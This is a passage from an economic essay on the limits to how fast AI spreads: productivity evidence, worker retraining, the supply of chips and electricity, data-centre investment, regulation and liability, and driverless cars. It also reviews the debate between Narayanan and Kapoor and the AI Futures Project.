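The evidence on generative AI is weaker. *The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) studied 809 American financial institutions from 2018 to 2025 and estimated that adoption lowered banks' return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' funds) by 4.28 percentage points. Kikuchi had expected large banks to lose more because of their complicated old computer systems, but smaller banks lost 5.17 points and larger ones 1.29. The study counted a bank as an adopter if its regulatory filings mentioned generative AI, which is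 a poor guide to whether its staff used it. Heavy spending on AI would also lower return on equity even if every employee became more productive.

Gains on single tasks have been easier to find than gains for whole companies. Baily and colleagues cite a field study in which call centre workers with an AI assistant were 14% more productive, and a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. Many of those firms had used it for only a year or two, so the survey is consistent with either a J-curve or a technology that will never add much.

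### Limited capacity to retrain workers

Reorganisation also displaces workers, and fast adoption displaces more of them at once. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models a country that can retrain only a limited number of people each year. It compares a slow path, on which AI goes from 10% to 90% of its eventual adoption in 14.6 years, with a fast path, on which this takes 4.4 years. AI eventually automates 35% of work tasks on both paths, but displacement peaks at 2.6% of the workforce a year on the slow path and 8.75% on the fast one.

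The number of people who complete retraining and find work each year is

completions = Z × (1 − e^(−ρ × U ÷ Z))

U is the number of displaced people still trying to return to work, and Z is the most people the system can handle in a year. The rate ρ is 1.26, so a person needs about nine or ten months if there is no queue. Suppose Z is 2.6% of the workforce. If 2% of the workforce is in the queue, about 1.6% of the workforce gets through in a year, and the average wait is roughly 15 months. If the queue grows to 10% of the workforce, only 2.6% of the workforce gets through in a year, and the wait rises to nearly four years.

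Some people give up and leave the labour force, often for early retirement or disability benefits. This is more likely when the wait is long or when many others are competing for the same new jobs, which lowers wages. In the model, 8.0% of displaced workers (about 2.5% of the whole workforce) leave for good on the slow path, and 26.0% (about 8% of the workforce) do so on the fast one. By the growth formula from the beginning, the extra loss of workers on the fast path would lower output by about 4%.

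Faster adoption also brings the benefits of AI sooner, so Levy Yeyati calculates how large they must be to justify the speed. AI would have to raise labour productivity by 12.0% for the faster path to increase the total value of output over time. The threshold falls to 7.2% if the free time of people who have stopped working also counts as a benefit. The paper's three outside estimates range from 1.4 to 9.4%, and only the highest exceeds the lower threshold. The 19% gain in the previous section's example would exceed both.

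A firm that automates has little reason to consider the longer wait it causes for others in the queue. At the peak of the slow path, displacing one more worker costs them the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. Five years later, the cost is 0.46 years. Firms may therefore automate earlier than is good for the economy as a whole.

The model's main weakness is that nobody knows the true retraining capacity. Levy Yeyati assumes a value, then calibrates the model so that exits on the slow path match the 8.0% derived from a survey of displaced American workers. With half the assumed capacity, exits are 24.4% on the slow path and 45.3% on the fast one. The main American programme for displaced workers formally trained only 37,119 of them in its 2024 programme year, while 2.6% of the American labour force is more than four million people. But most people who lose a job find another without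 formal training, and AI tutors might make retraining cheaper. If capacity grew by 5% a year, the lower threshold would fall from 7.2% to 6.5%.

The model gives good reason to think that more people will permanently leave work if AI spreads in five years than if it spreads in fifteen, but its exact percentages deserve little weight. It also assumes that enough jobs remain for retrained workers to move into. If AI could soon do those jobs too, retraining would help much less.

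### How far the comparison with electricity holds

AI avoids several obstacles that held up the electric motor. An office can use it on existing computers, without a new building. People give it instructions in ordinary language, and many have practised at home. A supplier can improve the product for all its customers overnight, whereas toolmakers needed decades to redesign their lathes and replace the old ones. AI can also help write the procedures, training material and software for its own installation, which would shorten the investment phase of the J-curve.

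Gwern Branwen, a writer on technology, observes in the *'tech economics' directory* that companies organise work around the individual human worker and have to rethink their processes to get much from automation. An insurer that gives each claims clerk an AI assistant has done roughly what the Taftville mill did with its motor. It would gain more by having AI settle routine claims and sending people only the disputed ones. To do that, it has to decide which claims are routine, retrain or move its clerks, and make someone responsible for wrong payments.

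Checking can use up much of the time AI saves. Suppose a report takes an employee 60 minutes to write. AI drafts it instantly, the employee spends c minutes checking it, and a share p of the drafts are so bad that the employee has to start again. The average time is c + 60 × p. If a check takes 15 minutes and a fifth of the drafts fail, the average is 27 minutes, a saving of 55%. If errors are hard to spot and a check takes 40 minutes, the average is 52 minutes, a saving of only 13%. More reliable AI lowers p, but c falls only when the firm trusts the system enough to check less, which usually requires a record of good results on the firm's own work.

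Rapid improvement can also slow reorganisation. A firm that spends a year designing a process around one AI model's weaknesses may find that the next model does not have them. Some managers will sensibly wait, as some factory owners must have done while engineers argued about group and unit drive. David argued that constant upgrades to personal computers similarly kept offices from settling into efficient routines.

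New companies can avoid much of this by organising themselves around AI from the start, just as new factories were the first to make full use of unit drive. They don't have to build a factory, so they could grow faster than manufacturers did in the 1920s. But they would have to win customers and staff from established firms before they made much difference to national output.

The need to reorganise makes a jump in output smaller when some firms take much longer than others. If every firm took the same time, the jump would come later but be just as large. In the previous section's fastest case, where adoption takes 4.4 years, a 19% gain adds 4.3 percentage points to growth at its peak. If firms then need seven years on average to reorganise, and about two-thirds take between three and eleven, the peak falls to about 1.6 points. That is close to the 1.3 points in the case where adoption takes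 14.6 years, even though nearly every firm here adopts AI within a few years.

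## Power, chips and buildings as limits on speed

Some delays are outside the control of the firm adopting a technology. A factory owner who wanted electric motors needed a power supply, and a farmer with a car needed a road passable in the rain. AI likewise depends on chips, buildings and electricity, in quantities that the technology industry has never had to provide.

### Networks that earlier technologies waited for

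In the mid-1930s about nine in ten urban American homes had electricity, but only about one in ten farms did, because a rural line had too few customers per mile to pay for itself. The federal government then began lending money to farmers' cooperatives to build lines, and by the early 1950s about nine in ten farms had power.

Interstate highways took even longer. In 1956 Congress approved 41,000 miles and expected builders to finish in about thirteen years. The last stretch of the original plan opened in 1992. The system cost about $129 billion, more than four times the early estimates, partly because of inflation.

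The American railway may be the closest parallel to the AI build-out, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). The network grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890, or 7.5% a year, and peaked at 254,000 in 1916. Railway companies eventually abandoned about 63% of the peak mileage, but mostly decades later, after cars and motorways had taken their traffic. EconoFact notes that railways made the canals of the early nineteenth century redundant, so canal owners had less time to earn their money back.

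Broadband spread much faster. Few American homes had it in 2000 and about half did by 2007, largely because companies could use telephone and cable-television wires that were already in place. AI has a similar advantage in reaching users because it travels over the internet, but the data centres that run it are mostly new.

### The scale of AI investment

Wachter and Wachter added up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which build most of these data centres.

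| Year | Capital spending, five firms | Compared with US GDP | Compared with US private fixed investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% | 13.7% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% | 19.2% |

The firms spend some of this money abroad and some on things like warehouses, so the percentages are rough. Even so, telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s, and AI spending passed that level in 2026.

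The research firm TrendForce, whose wider count includes four Chinese companies, forecasts capital spending of $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). Not all of the increase will buy extra computing, because component prices are also rising, as EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports.

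### Chips

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia and most other AI chip designers. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that developing a new generation of chips, preparing the factories and reaching high-volume output now takes five to seven years. SemiWiki quotes him on the later stages, saying that a factory takes two to three years to build and one or two more to reach full production.

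TSMC has almost no spare factory capacity. S&P Global (2026) put its factory utilisation at 96.6% in the second quarter of 2026. The company is converting older equipment to make newer chips and adding several factories for its 3-nanometre chips. One in Taiwan is due to start in early 2027 and one in Japan in 2028, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. In October 2026 TSMC added another in Taiwan to its plans, due in the first half of 2028, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's results. TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way worldwide.

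Those projects will not end the shortage soon. TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. TSMC's capacity has historically grown by only about 5 to 9% a year.

Packaging, the step that joins processors and fast memory into one unit, is also scarce. Wei said that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts capacity for the main AI packaging method at about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, with a plan for 260,000 by 2028, which would be growth of about 41% a year. These figures come from the trade press rather than from TSMC. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) reports that packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. That lead time suggests that packaging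 can expand faster than chip production.

### Data centres and electricity

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that a data centre takes two to three years to build, while a new transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight. In the United States, power plants also wait for permission to connect to the grid. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the typical time from applying for a connection to opening rose from less than two years for projects that opened in 2008 to nearly five years for those that opened in 2023. A developer can avoid some of the wait by putting gas turbines beside the data centre, but by 2025 the makers of large turbines had years of orders to fill.

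The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's consumption. That is an average of 47 gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly what 800,000 American homes use. The agency expected data-centre use to reach 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, an average of 108 GW, but it made that forecast before companies doubled their investment in 2026.

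Estimates of the cost of a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity, including the chips, range from $10 billion to $40 billion. Wachter and Wachter use $12.5 billion. At that price, the five firms' 2026 budget would pay for 60 GW, more than all the world's data centres used in 2024. At $40 billion, it would pay for 19 GW, which seems more plausible given how long construction takes.

The amount of AI that suppliers can run depends on whichever is scarcest:

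computing in service = the smallest of (chips, data-centre space, electricity)

If a year's output of chips needs 30 GW and the grid can supply only 20 GW, making more chips does not add usable computing capacity. For most of 2026, chips seem to have been scarcer than power or buildings. According to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, TSMC's managers told analysts in January that the big cloud companies had planned their power supply five or six years ahead and that TSMC's own output was the main bottleneck. In October, after sending a team to inspect American power supplies and building sites, TSMC still found that demand exceeded what it could make.

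TSMC benefits when investors believe that demand is strong. But it would lose a great deal of money if it built factories for chips that customers could not plug in, so it has reason to check that they can. Wei said that each customer may be honest but "all the truth together is not a truth", so he discounts their forecasts.

Electricity could become the tighter limit later in the decade, because a transmission line can take longer to build than a chip factory. Companies are making commitments years ahead. By March 2026, Microsoft had signed $197 billion of leases that had not yet begun, some of which start as late as 2031.

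### Robots

AI can do office work on a computer, but it needs machinery to do physical work. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024. Most were arms fixed to a factory floor, repeating a few movements, and could not tidy a hotel room or wire a house.

Factories installed 542,000 robots in 2024, slightly fewer than in 2022. Flat sales suggest that weak demand has limited the industry more than factory capacity has. If AI made robots much more useful, demand would rise and production would become the limit. If manufacturers doubled their output every year from the 2024 level, they would need almost seven years to build 100 million robots, which is fewer than one for every thirty workers in the world. If output grew by 20% a year, they would need about nineteen years.

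Manufacturers can sometimes expand quickly. Tesla opened its Shanghai car plant less than a year after breaking ground in 2019. But a robot factory also needs motors, precision gears and batteries, and the suppliers of those parts would have to expand too.

### Limits on using AI's output

Chips and electricity limit how much AI people can run, and laboratories, building sites and machinery limit what they can do with the results. Suppose a bridge normally takes two years to design and three to build. If AI cut the design work to a month, the project would take 37 months instead of 60, because a construction crew would still have to pour the concrete and wait for it to set. Speeding up the design further could save at most one more month.

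The same limit applies to chip factories. By Wei's figures, TSMC would still need three to five years to build a factory and reach full output even if AI eliminated the development work on a new generation of chips.

AI can help people get more from the equipment they have. A laboratory that can test 20 compounds a month needs five months to test 100 candidates, but only one month if AI correctly picks out the 20 most promising. The gain depends on how accurate the predictions are, and researchers may have to run many experiments before they trust them.

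Much of a modern economy's output, such as software, accounts and legal advice, needs no laboratory or building site. The main physical limit on that work is the supply of computing.

### What the spending implies about expected productivity

Wachter and Wachter use the spending figures to infer how much more productive the companies' managers think AI has become. In their model, managers buy equipment until another dollar of it would only just earn back its cost, and the amount they want rises in proportion to productivity. Managers who triple their firm's equipment must therefore believe that its productivity has roughly tripled.

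The calculation starts from the $155 billion that the five firms spent in 2022. If a quarter of their equipment wears out each year, that spending was enough to maintain a stock worth $620 billion. Now suppose that productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor x. In 2024 the firms replace a quarter of the old stock and expand it to x times its former size. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock. In billions of dollars,

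total spending = 620 × (0.25 + (x − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × x)

Spending for 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, including the forecasts, which gives an x of about 2.7.

The AI sector produced about 3% of American output before the boom, so making it 2.7 times as large adds about 5% to GDP. Wachter and Wachter then allow for further booms of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in each of 2029 and 2030.

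| Scenario | Further booms | Probability in the model | AI share of output | Total addition to GDP by 2030 | Addition per year, 2024–30, compounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8.0% | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.0% | 19.7% | 2.6% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 38.7% | 58.2% | 6.8% |

If normal growth is about 2%, the singularity scenario means growth of nearly 9% a year, an economic jump but far from explosive growth. But only the moderate scenario follows from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% probabilities to represent maximum uncertainty, so the table doesn't show that investors expect growth of 9%.

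The estimate of 2.7 is also uncertain because nearly half of the $2,452 billion is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate for 2027, a year for which the companies had published no budgets. If spending in 2027 matched 2026, x would be about 2.4. Goldman Sachs, however, expects spending to rise. A Saudi newspaper report, الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026), gives the bank's forecast as $1.2 trillion for five American firms, which would need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue to break even.

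Some of the model's other assumptions make x too low. It assumes that managers expect only to break even, but if they expect large profits, they must believe in a larger boom. It also assumes that the firms bought most of their new equipment in 2024, although their purchases grew each year. Moving the purchases to the end of the period raises x to between 3.4 and 5.0, according to Wachter and Wachter's slides summarising the paper.

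The model measures only what managers believe, and the more serious doubt is whether they are right. They may be too optimistic about AI, and if so, an investment bust would follow. Each of the five firms may also be spending as if it will win most of the market, which they cannot all do.

The model also leaves out the lead times for chips and power. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that these are very important, but assume that from 2029 firms each year close a third of the gap between the equipment they have and the equipment they want. In the singularity scenario, firms eventually want $12.8 trillion of AI equipment. At $12.5 billion per gigawatt, that equipment would draw about 1,020 GW. Running it constantly would take roughly twice the electricity the United States now generates, or nearly 30% of the world's. Even at $40 billion per gigawatt, it would take well over half of the American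 total. Companies could not connect that much equipment by 2030, so the singularity scenario would arrive later than in the model unless AI became far more efficient with power.

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows financial analysts' average forecast rising to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then staying between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. That is well above the $441 billion a year that spending eventually falls to in the moderate scenario, and close to the $1.186 trillion in the transformative one. But forecasts for distant years often just extend the forecast for the nearest year, so this is weak evidence that analysts expect another boom.

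### What the boom displaces

When an economy is near full employment, builders of data centres have to draw materials and workers, such as electricians, from other projects like housebuilding. Heavy borrowing by technology companies can also push up interest rates for other borrowers.

Signs of this appeared in 2026. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that American investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, while investment in housing shrank at a rate of 3.3% as data centres displaced home building. Expensive mortgages and high house prices can also depress home building, so AI may not explain the whole decline.

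Makers of consumer electronics are also losing out. Wei said in July that rising component prices were hurting sales of cheaper devices. TSMC's revenue from smartphone chips fell by 4% in the second quarter of 2026, while its revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI, grew by 20%.

Because of displacement, the AI sector can grow quickly while total output grows much less. Imports further weaken the link between AI spending and total output. When an American company buys a $30,000 chip from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $30,000. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so the purchase itself adds nothing to American GDP. The chip adds to output later, if people use it to produce something of value.

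### How far money can buy speed

Companies have already invested heavily because they expect high returns. The five firms' spending is on course to be nearly five times as high in 2026 as in 2022. TSMC raised its own investment from about $41 billion in 2025 to a planned $60–64 billion in 2026. Companies can also pay to get around bottlenecks, and builders can move very fast when time matters more than cost, as in wartime. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI said it had got 100,000 AI chips running in Memphis within 122 days by moving into an empty factory and bringing in portable gas turbines.

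Such shortcuts are hard to repeat on a large scale, because the supply of spare turbines and empty factories with good power connections is limited. They are also hard to find in chipmaking. TSMC had strong reasons to hurry, but it moved up the opening of its second Arizona factory only from the second half of 2027 to the third quarter of that year. If a breakthrough in 2027 made AI far more valuable, the supply of chips until about 2030 would depend mostly on factories that TSMC and its rivals had already started building.

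Companies could still get more AI from the chips they had by moving them from less valuable uses and by writing software that needs less computing for the same task. These gains multiply. If the stock of AI chips grew by 40% a year and better software halved the computing needed for each task every year, the amount of work AI could do would grow 2.8-fold a year, or about 22-fold in three years. That would be enough to transform office work, if firms could reorganise around it and AI did the work well. Builders and care workers would see much less change, because transforming their work could take 100 million robots, which better software can't supply.

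## Laws, professions and organisations as limits on speed

A company with enough chips, electricity and trained staff may still need permission to use AI. A regulator may have to approve the product, a court may make the company pay for the AI's mistakes, and workers or voters may object. These obstacles are central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did.

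### The normal-technology argument

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that invention, product development and diffusion each have their own speed limits. They do not mean that AI is minor. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, compares its scale to that of the industrial revolution.

Invention slows when researchers crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. Product development is slow because a system that usually works may still be too unreliable to sell. Much of what organisations know is unwritten, so developers may have to repeat their trial and error in each industry. Adoption then takes time because people have to change their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. If AI saves a quarter of those hours, labour productivity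 rises by 0.1 to 0.9%. Wider adoption may also require new laws and new ways of running firms.

They expect the slowest change where errors can do serious harm. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most use simple statistical methods that are decades old, partly because complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it flagged were ones doctors had already spotted.

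Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, but practising law is different from answering exam questions. Sorting legal requests by subject is easy to test because each request has a right answer. Automating the preparation of court filings would change the profession far more, but that work takes judgement and is hard to grade. Models have since largely solved many benchmarks that were hard in 2025, which Narayanan and Kapoor expected, so this does not contradict their argument.

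Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), arguing that use can lag far behind access. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. They add that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis, since the main limits lie outside the technology. This makes the thesis hard to test from news about AI capabilities.

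*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published by the magazine Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Both sides agree that the normal-technology view will have failed if companies develop and deploy "strong AGI" within a decade. The statement defines this as AI that can do virtually everything people do, just as well, but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen, because they think such a system would need long experience of the real world.

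Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) treat the obstacles as changeable. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they announce a research organisation that will study how to reform institutions so that AI's benefits arrive sooner.

### Approval and liability in medicine

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an international review by independent experts, notes that medical AI can face long delays even after studies show that it is accurate. In the United States, the maker of a diagnostic tool usually needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A hospital must then check that the tool works on its own patients and equipment, and insurers must decide whether to pay for it. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand AI devices, most of them for reading medical images, so clearance alone does not explain the slow uptake.

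Liability can keep a hospital from relying on AI that makes fewer mistakes than its doctors. A doctor who followed normal practice can often defend a missed diagnosis in court, but no established practice yet covers a scan that only a machine has read. In a made-up example, radiologists miss a serious disease in 4 of every 10,000 scans, and one miss in ten leads to a $500,000 payout, for an average of $20 per scan. An AI system misses only 2 in 10,000, but half of its misses lead to the same payout, for an average of $50 per scan. Even if the AI saves $15 of a radiologist's time on each scan, the hospital loses $15 per scan by using it.

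The hospital would switch if the AI's misses fell below 1.4 in 10,000, or if courts treated its errors as they treat a doctor's. Either better technology or a change in the law could therefore overcome this barrier.

Radiology also gives reason for caution about forecasts. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would surpass them within five years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan points out that official projections still show the profession growing for decades. Liability may be part of the reason, but demand for scans has grown, and radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures. Narayanan does not think the profession is growing because radiologists outperform AI at some identified skill.

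### Licences, purchasing rules and opposition

About a fifth of American workers hold a government licence. Licensing laws protect the public from incompetent practitioners, but they also reserve work for people. In 2023 the start-up DoNotPay planned to have a chatbot advise a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece, but dropped the plan after state bar officials warned its founder that he could be prosecuted. In 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy. States can also loosen their rules. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system renews some routine prescriptions.

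Allowing AI into a profession may produce little value if the institutions around it stay the same. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in competitive fields such as law, productivity gains can feed an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write three times as many pages, the judge has more to read and the case may take longer.

Government purchasing is slow for different reasons. An agency usually has to specify what it wants, invite bids and secure funding, then keep the old system running while it tests the new one. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious cost. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office judged 51 of the country's 138 air traffic control systems unsustainable. But agencies can buy some AI services quickly. In 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four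 AI companies. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says this was over a year earlier than in the group's *AI 2027* scenario.

People who would lose from a technology often resist it, and they can succeed if they control something the economy needs. In October 2024 dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days, partly over automation. Their new six-year contract bars port operators from installing equipment that works with no human involvement.

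Wider public opposition can last much longer, and it can keep a profitable technology out of a rich economy even while competitors use it. More than 90% of the corn and soybeans that American farmers plant are genetically modified. European farmers grow almost no genetically modified crops because many consumers and governments object, and this gap has lasted for a quarter of a century.

AI has determined opponents too. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk in a series on AI in education, Watters (2026) objects even to calling AI a normal technology. Reducing AI's errors will not win over a parent who wants no AI in the classroom. Narayanan expects the political backlash to grow if AI researchers simply accept that AI will do much of their work, because the rest of the world is watching how they respond.

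### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have faced most of these obstacles. Google began its project in 2009, and Waymo, the company that grew out of it, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Narayanan and Kapoor trace the technology's development back over two decades and contrast it with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play superhuman chess in a few hours by playing against itself. AlphaZero could lose games harmlessly as it learned, but a car company has to expand in small steps because each mistake could kill someone.

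Proving that the cars are safe is also slow. If a fleet causes r deaths per mile on average, the probability that it drives M miles without a death is e^(−r × M). To be 95% confident that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, it must drive so far without a death that a fleet with the human death rate would have had only a 5% chance of doing the same:

miles needed = 3 ÷ human deaths per mile

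In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance, while 3,600 cars would need about four months. Regulators have reason to keep a fleet small until the cars are shown to be safe, but a small fleet takes far longer to show this. Injuries and minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so they provide earlier but less complete evidence.

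Accidents ended two of the main American self-driving car projects. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and the company sold its self-driving unit two years later. In 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later stopped funding its robotaxis. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that Waymo pulled ahead because it was more careful, and that regulators helped by keeping rules light while threatening to revoke licences. Their argument is plausible for Cruise, but four companies (Uber, Cruise, Waymo and Tesla) are too few to establish a general rule.

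Waymo is now expanding quickly. Its September openings in Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought it to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). At first it admitted riders gradually from a sign-up list, but in mid-October it announced that anyone in San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio could hail a car (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Later that month it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

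In September 2026 Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, a record of about 51,000 a day, according to state data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That is about 357,000 a week, more than the 250,000 it gave across all its cities in April 2025. But it is only one ride a day for every 770 Californians, and the cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. Bloomberg figures in Herger (2026), *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, add up to at least 3,600 cars nationwide, including more than 1,200 in and around San Francisco.

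Reliability no longer seems to be the main limit on the spread of self-driving cars in the cities Waymo serves. Kapoor and colleagues describe the cars as safer than human drivers and criticise people who resist them anyway. Waymo still needs more cars and depots, and permission to operate in new places. Who gives that permission matters a great deal. In 2023 San Francisco officials complained that driverless cars were getting in the way of fire engines, but a state commission had the power to decide, and it approved the expansion. That year California's legislature voted, with the support of the truck drivers' union, to require a human in heavy self-driving trucks, but the governor vetoed the bill.

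### When rules gave way

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu review whether AI that replaces labour could cause explosive growth. They judge that regulation might prevent it but probably would not. One precedent they cite is England's failed attempt to keep its industrial lead by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, left for the United States in 1789 and built water-powered spinning machines there largely from memory.

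England's failed ban shows that a country struggles to keep a valuable technology from spreading abroad. It is weaker evidence that a country cannot limit a technology's use at home. One emigrant was enough to defeat the ban, but a hospital cannot easily hide that it has replaced its doctors with AI.

The pandemic is better evidence that domestic rules can change quickly. In March 2020 the US government let Medicare, its health insurance programme for older people, pay for video appointments with patients at home, anywhere in the country. Many states also let doctors treat patients across state lines. Medicare patients had about 840,000 remote appointments in 2019 and 52.7 million in 2020, according to the Department of Health and Human Services. The technology had existed for years, so most of the rise came from the new rules and the fear of infection. Congress has since extended the Medicare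 rules several times.

Covid-19 vaccines also arrived much faster than usual. The FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, while the previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years. Governments paid for doses in advance, and companies overlapped stages of work they normally do in turn. But the main trial, with about 44,000 volunteers, took several months because the researchers had to wait until enough volunteers caught the disease, and faster paperwork would not have shortened that wait. The final analysis counted 162 cases in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group.

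Emergency powers worked in 2020 because most people agreed that delay was deadly. Economic competition could create similar pressure, which would grow with the size of the gain. If AI adds 1 percentage point a year to growth, a country that waits five years ends up with rivals about 5% richer than it is. If AI adds 10 points, they end up about 60% richer. Rules that could withstand the pressure in the first case might not survive it in the second. But AI powerful enough to add 10 points would also threaten more jobs, and the workers at risk could vote to keep the rules.

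AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive users, not the most cautious institutions, set the pace of adoption. It cites studies in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also says that many employees use AI against company policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most of this use is mundane. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The two figures for doctors are hard to reconcile, probably because the surveys asked different questions of different people. Either way, unofficial use can raise output only by a limited amount. A doctor who unofficially consults a chatbot may make better decisions, but the hospital cannot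 treat ten times as many patients unless it lets AI see them without a doctor.

### Critics and replies

AI Futures Project's main objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is that AI will learn to improve itself within two to ten years. In its view, the usual barriers would hardly slow this process, because AI companies face little regulation and already use their own latest models. The resulting systems could then help governments reduce bureaucracy. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

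The two sides also disagree about how fast AI can learn in the real world. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so AI Futures Project sees no reason why future AI should need decades of data. This is a strong reply to the claim that developing products must take decades, but developers would still need to show that an AI that learns quickly is safe. Regulators can reasonably ask for more evidence than the short test a teenager takes to get a licence, because a software fault could affect thousands of cars on the same day, while a teenager endangers only the people near one car.

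theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, makes the case from generality. If AI can do everything better than people, it can also do any new jobs that it creates, so no work is left for people. The argument assumes that whoever does a job better will end up doing it. Driverless cars are a counterexample so far, since people still do nearly all the driving in places where the machines are safer. The assumption may hold in the long run, but the argument gives no reason to expect the change within a few years.

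Another critic, the journalist Derek Thompson, agrees in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI has affected jobs slowly, but he rejects the word "normal" because of AI's dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan accept in their May 2026 reply, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, that slow adoption does not protect against criminals, who do not need an organisation's approval to cause harm. They also say that the US government has become slow to act because so many people can veto a decision. This could delay both the reforms needed for AI to spread and defences against its misuse.

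### Reliability, law and consent

More reliable AI would remove some of these limits without any change in the law, but others depend on decisions that people could make quickly or refuse to make for decades.

| Limit | Would fewer AI errors ease it? | What else would ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms' own fear of costly mistakes | Yes, once they have seen good results | Insurance |
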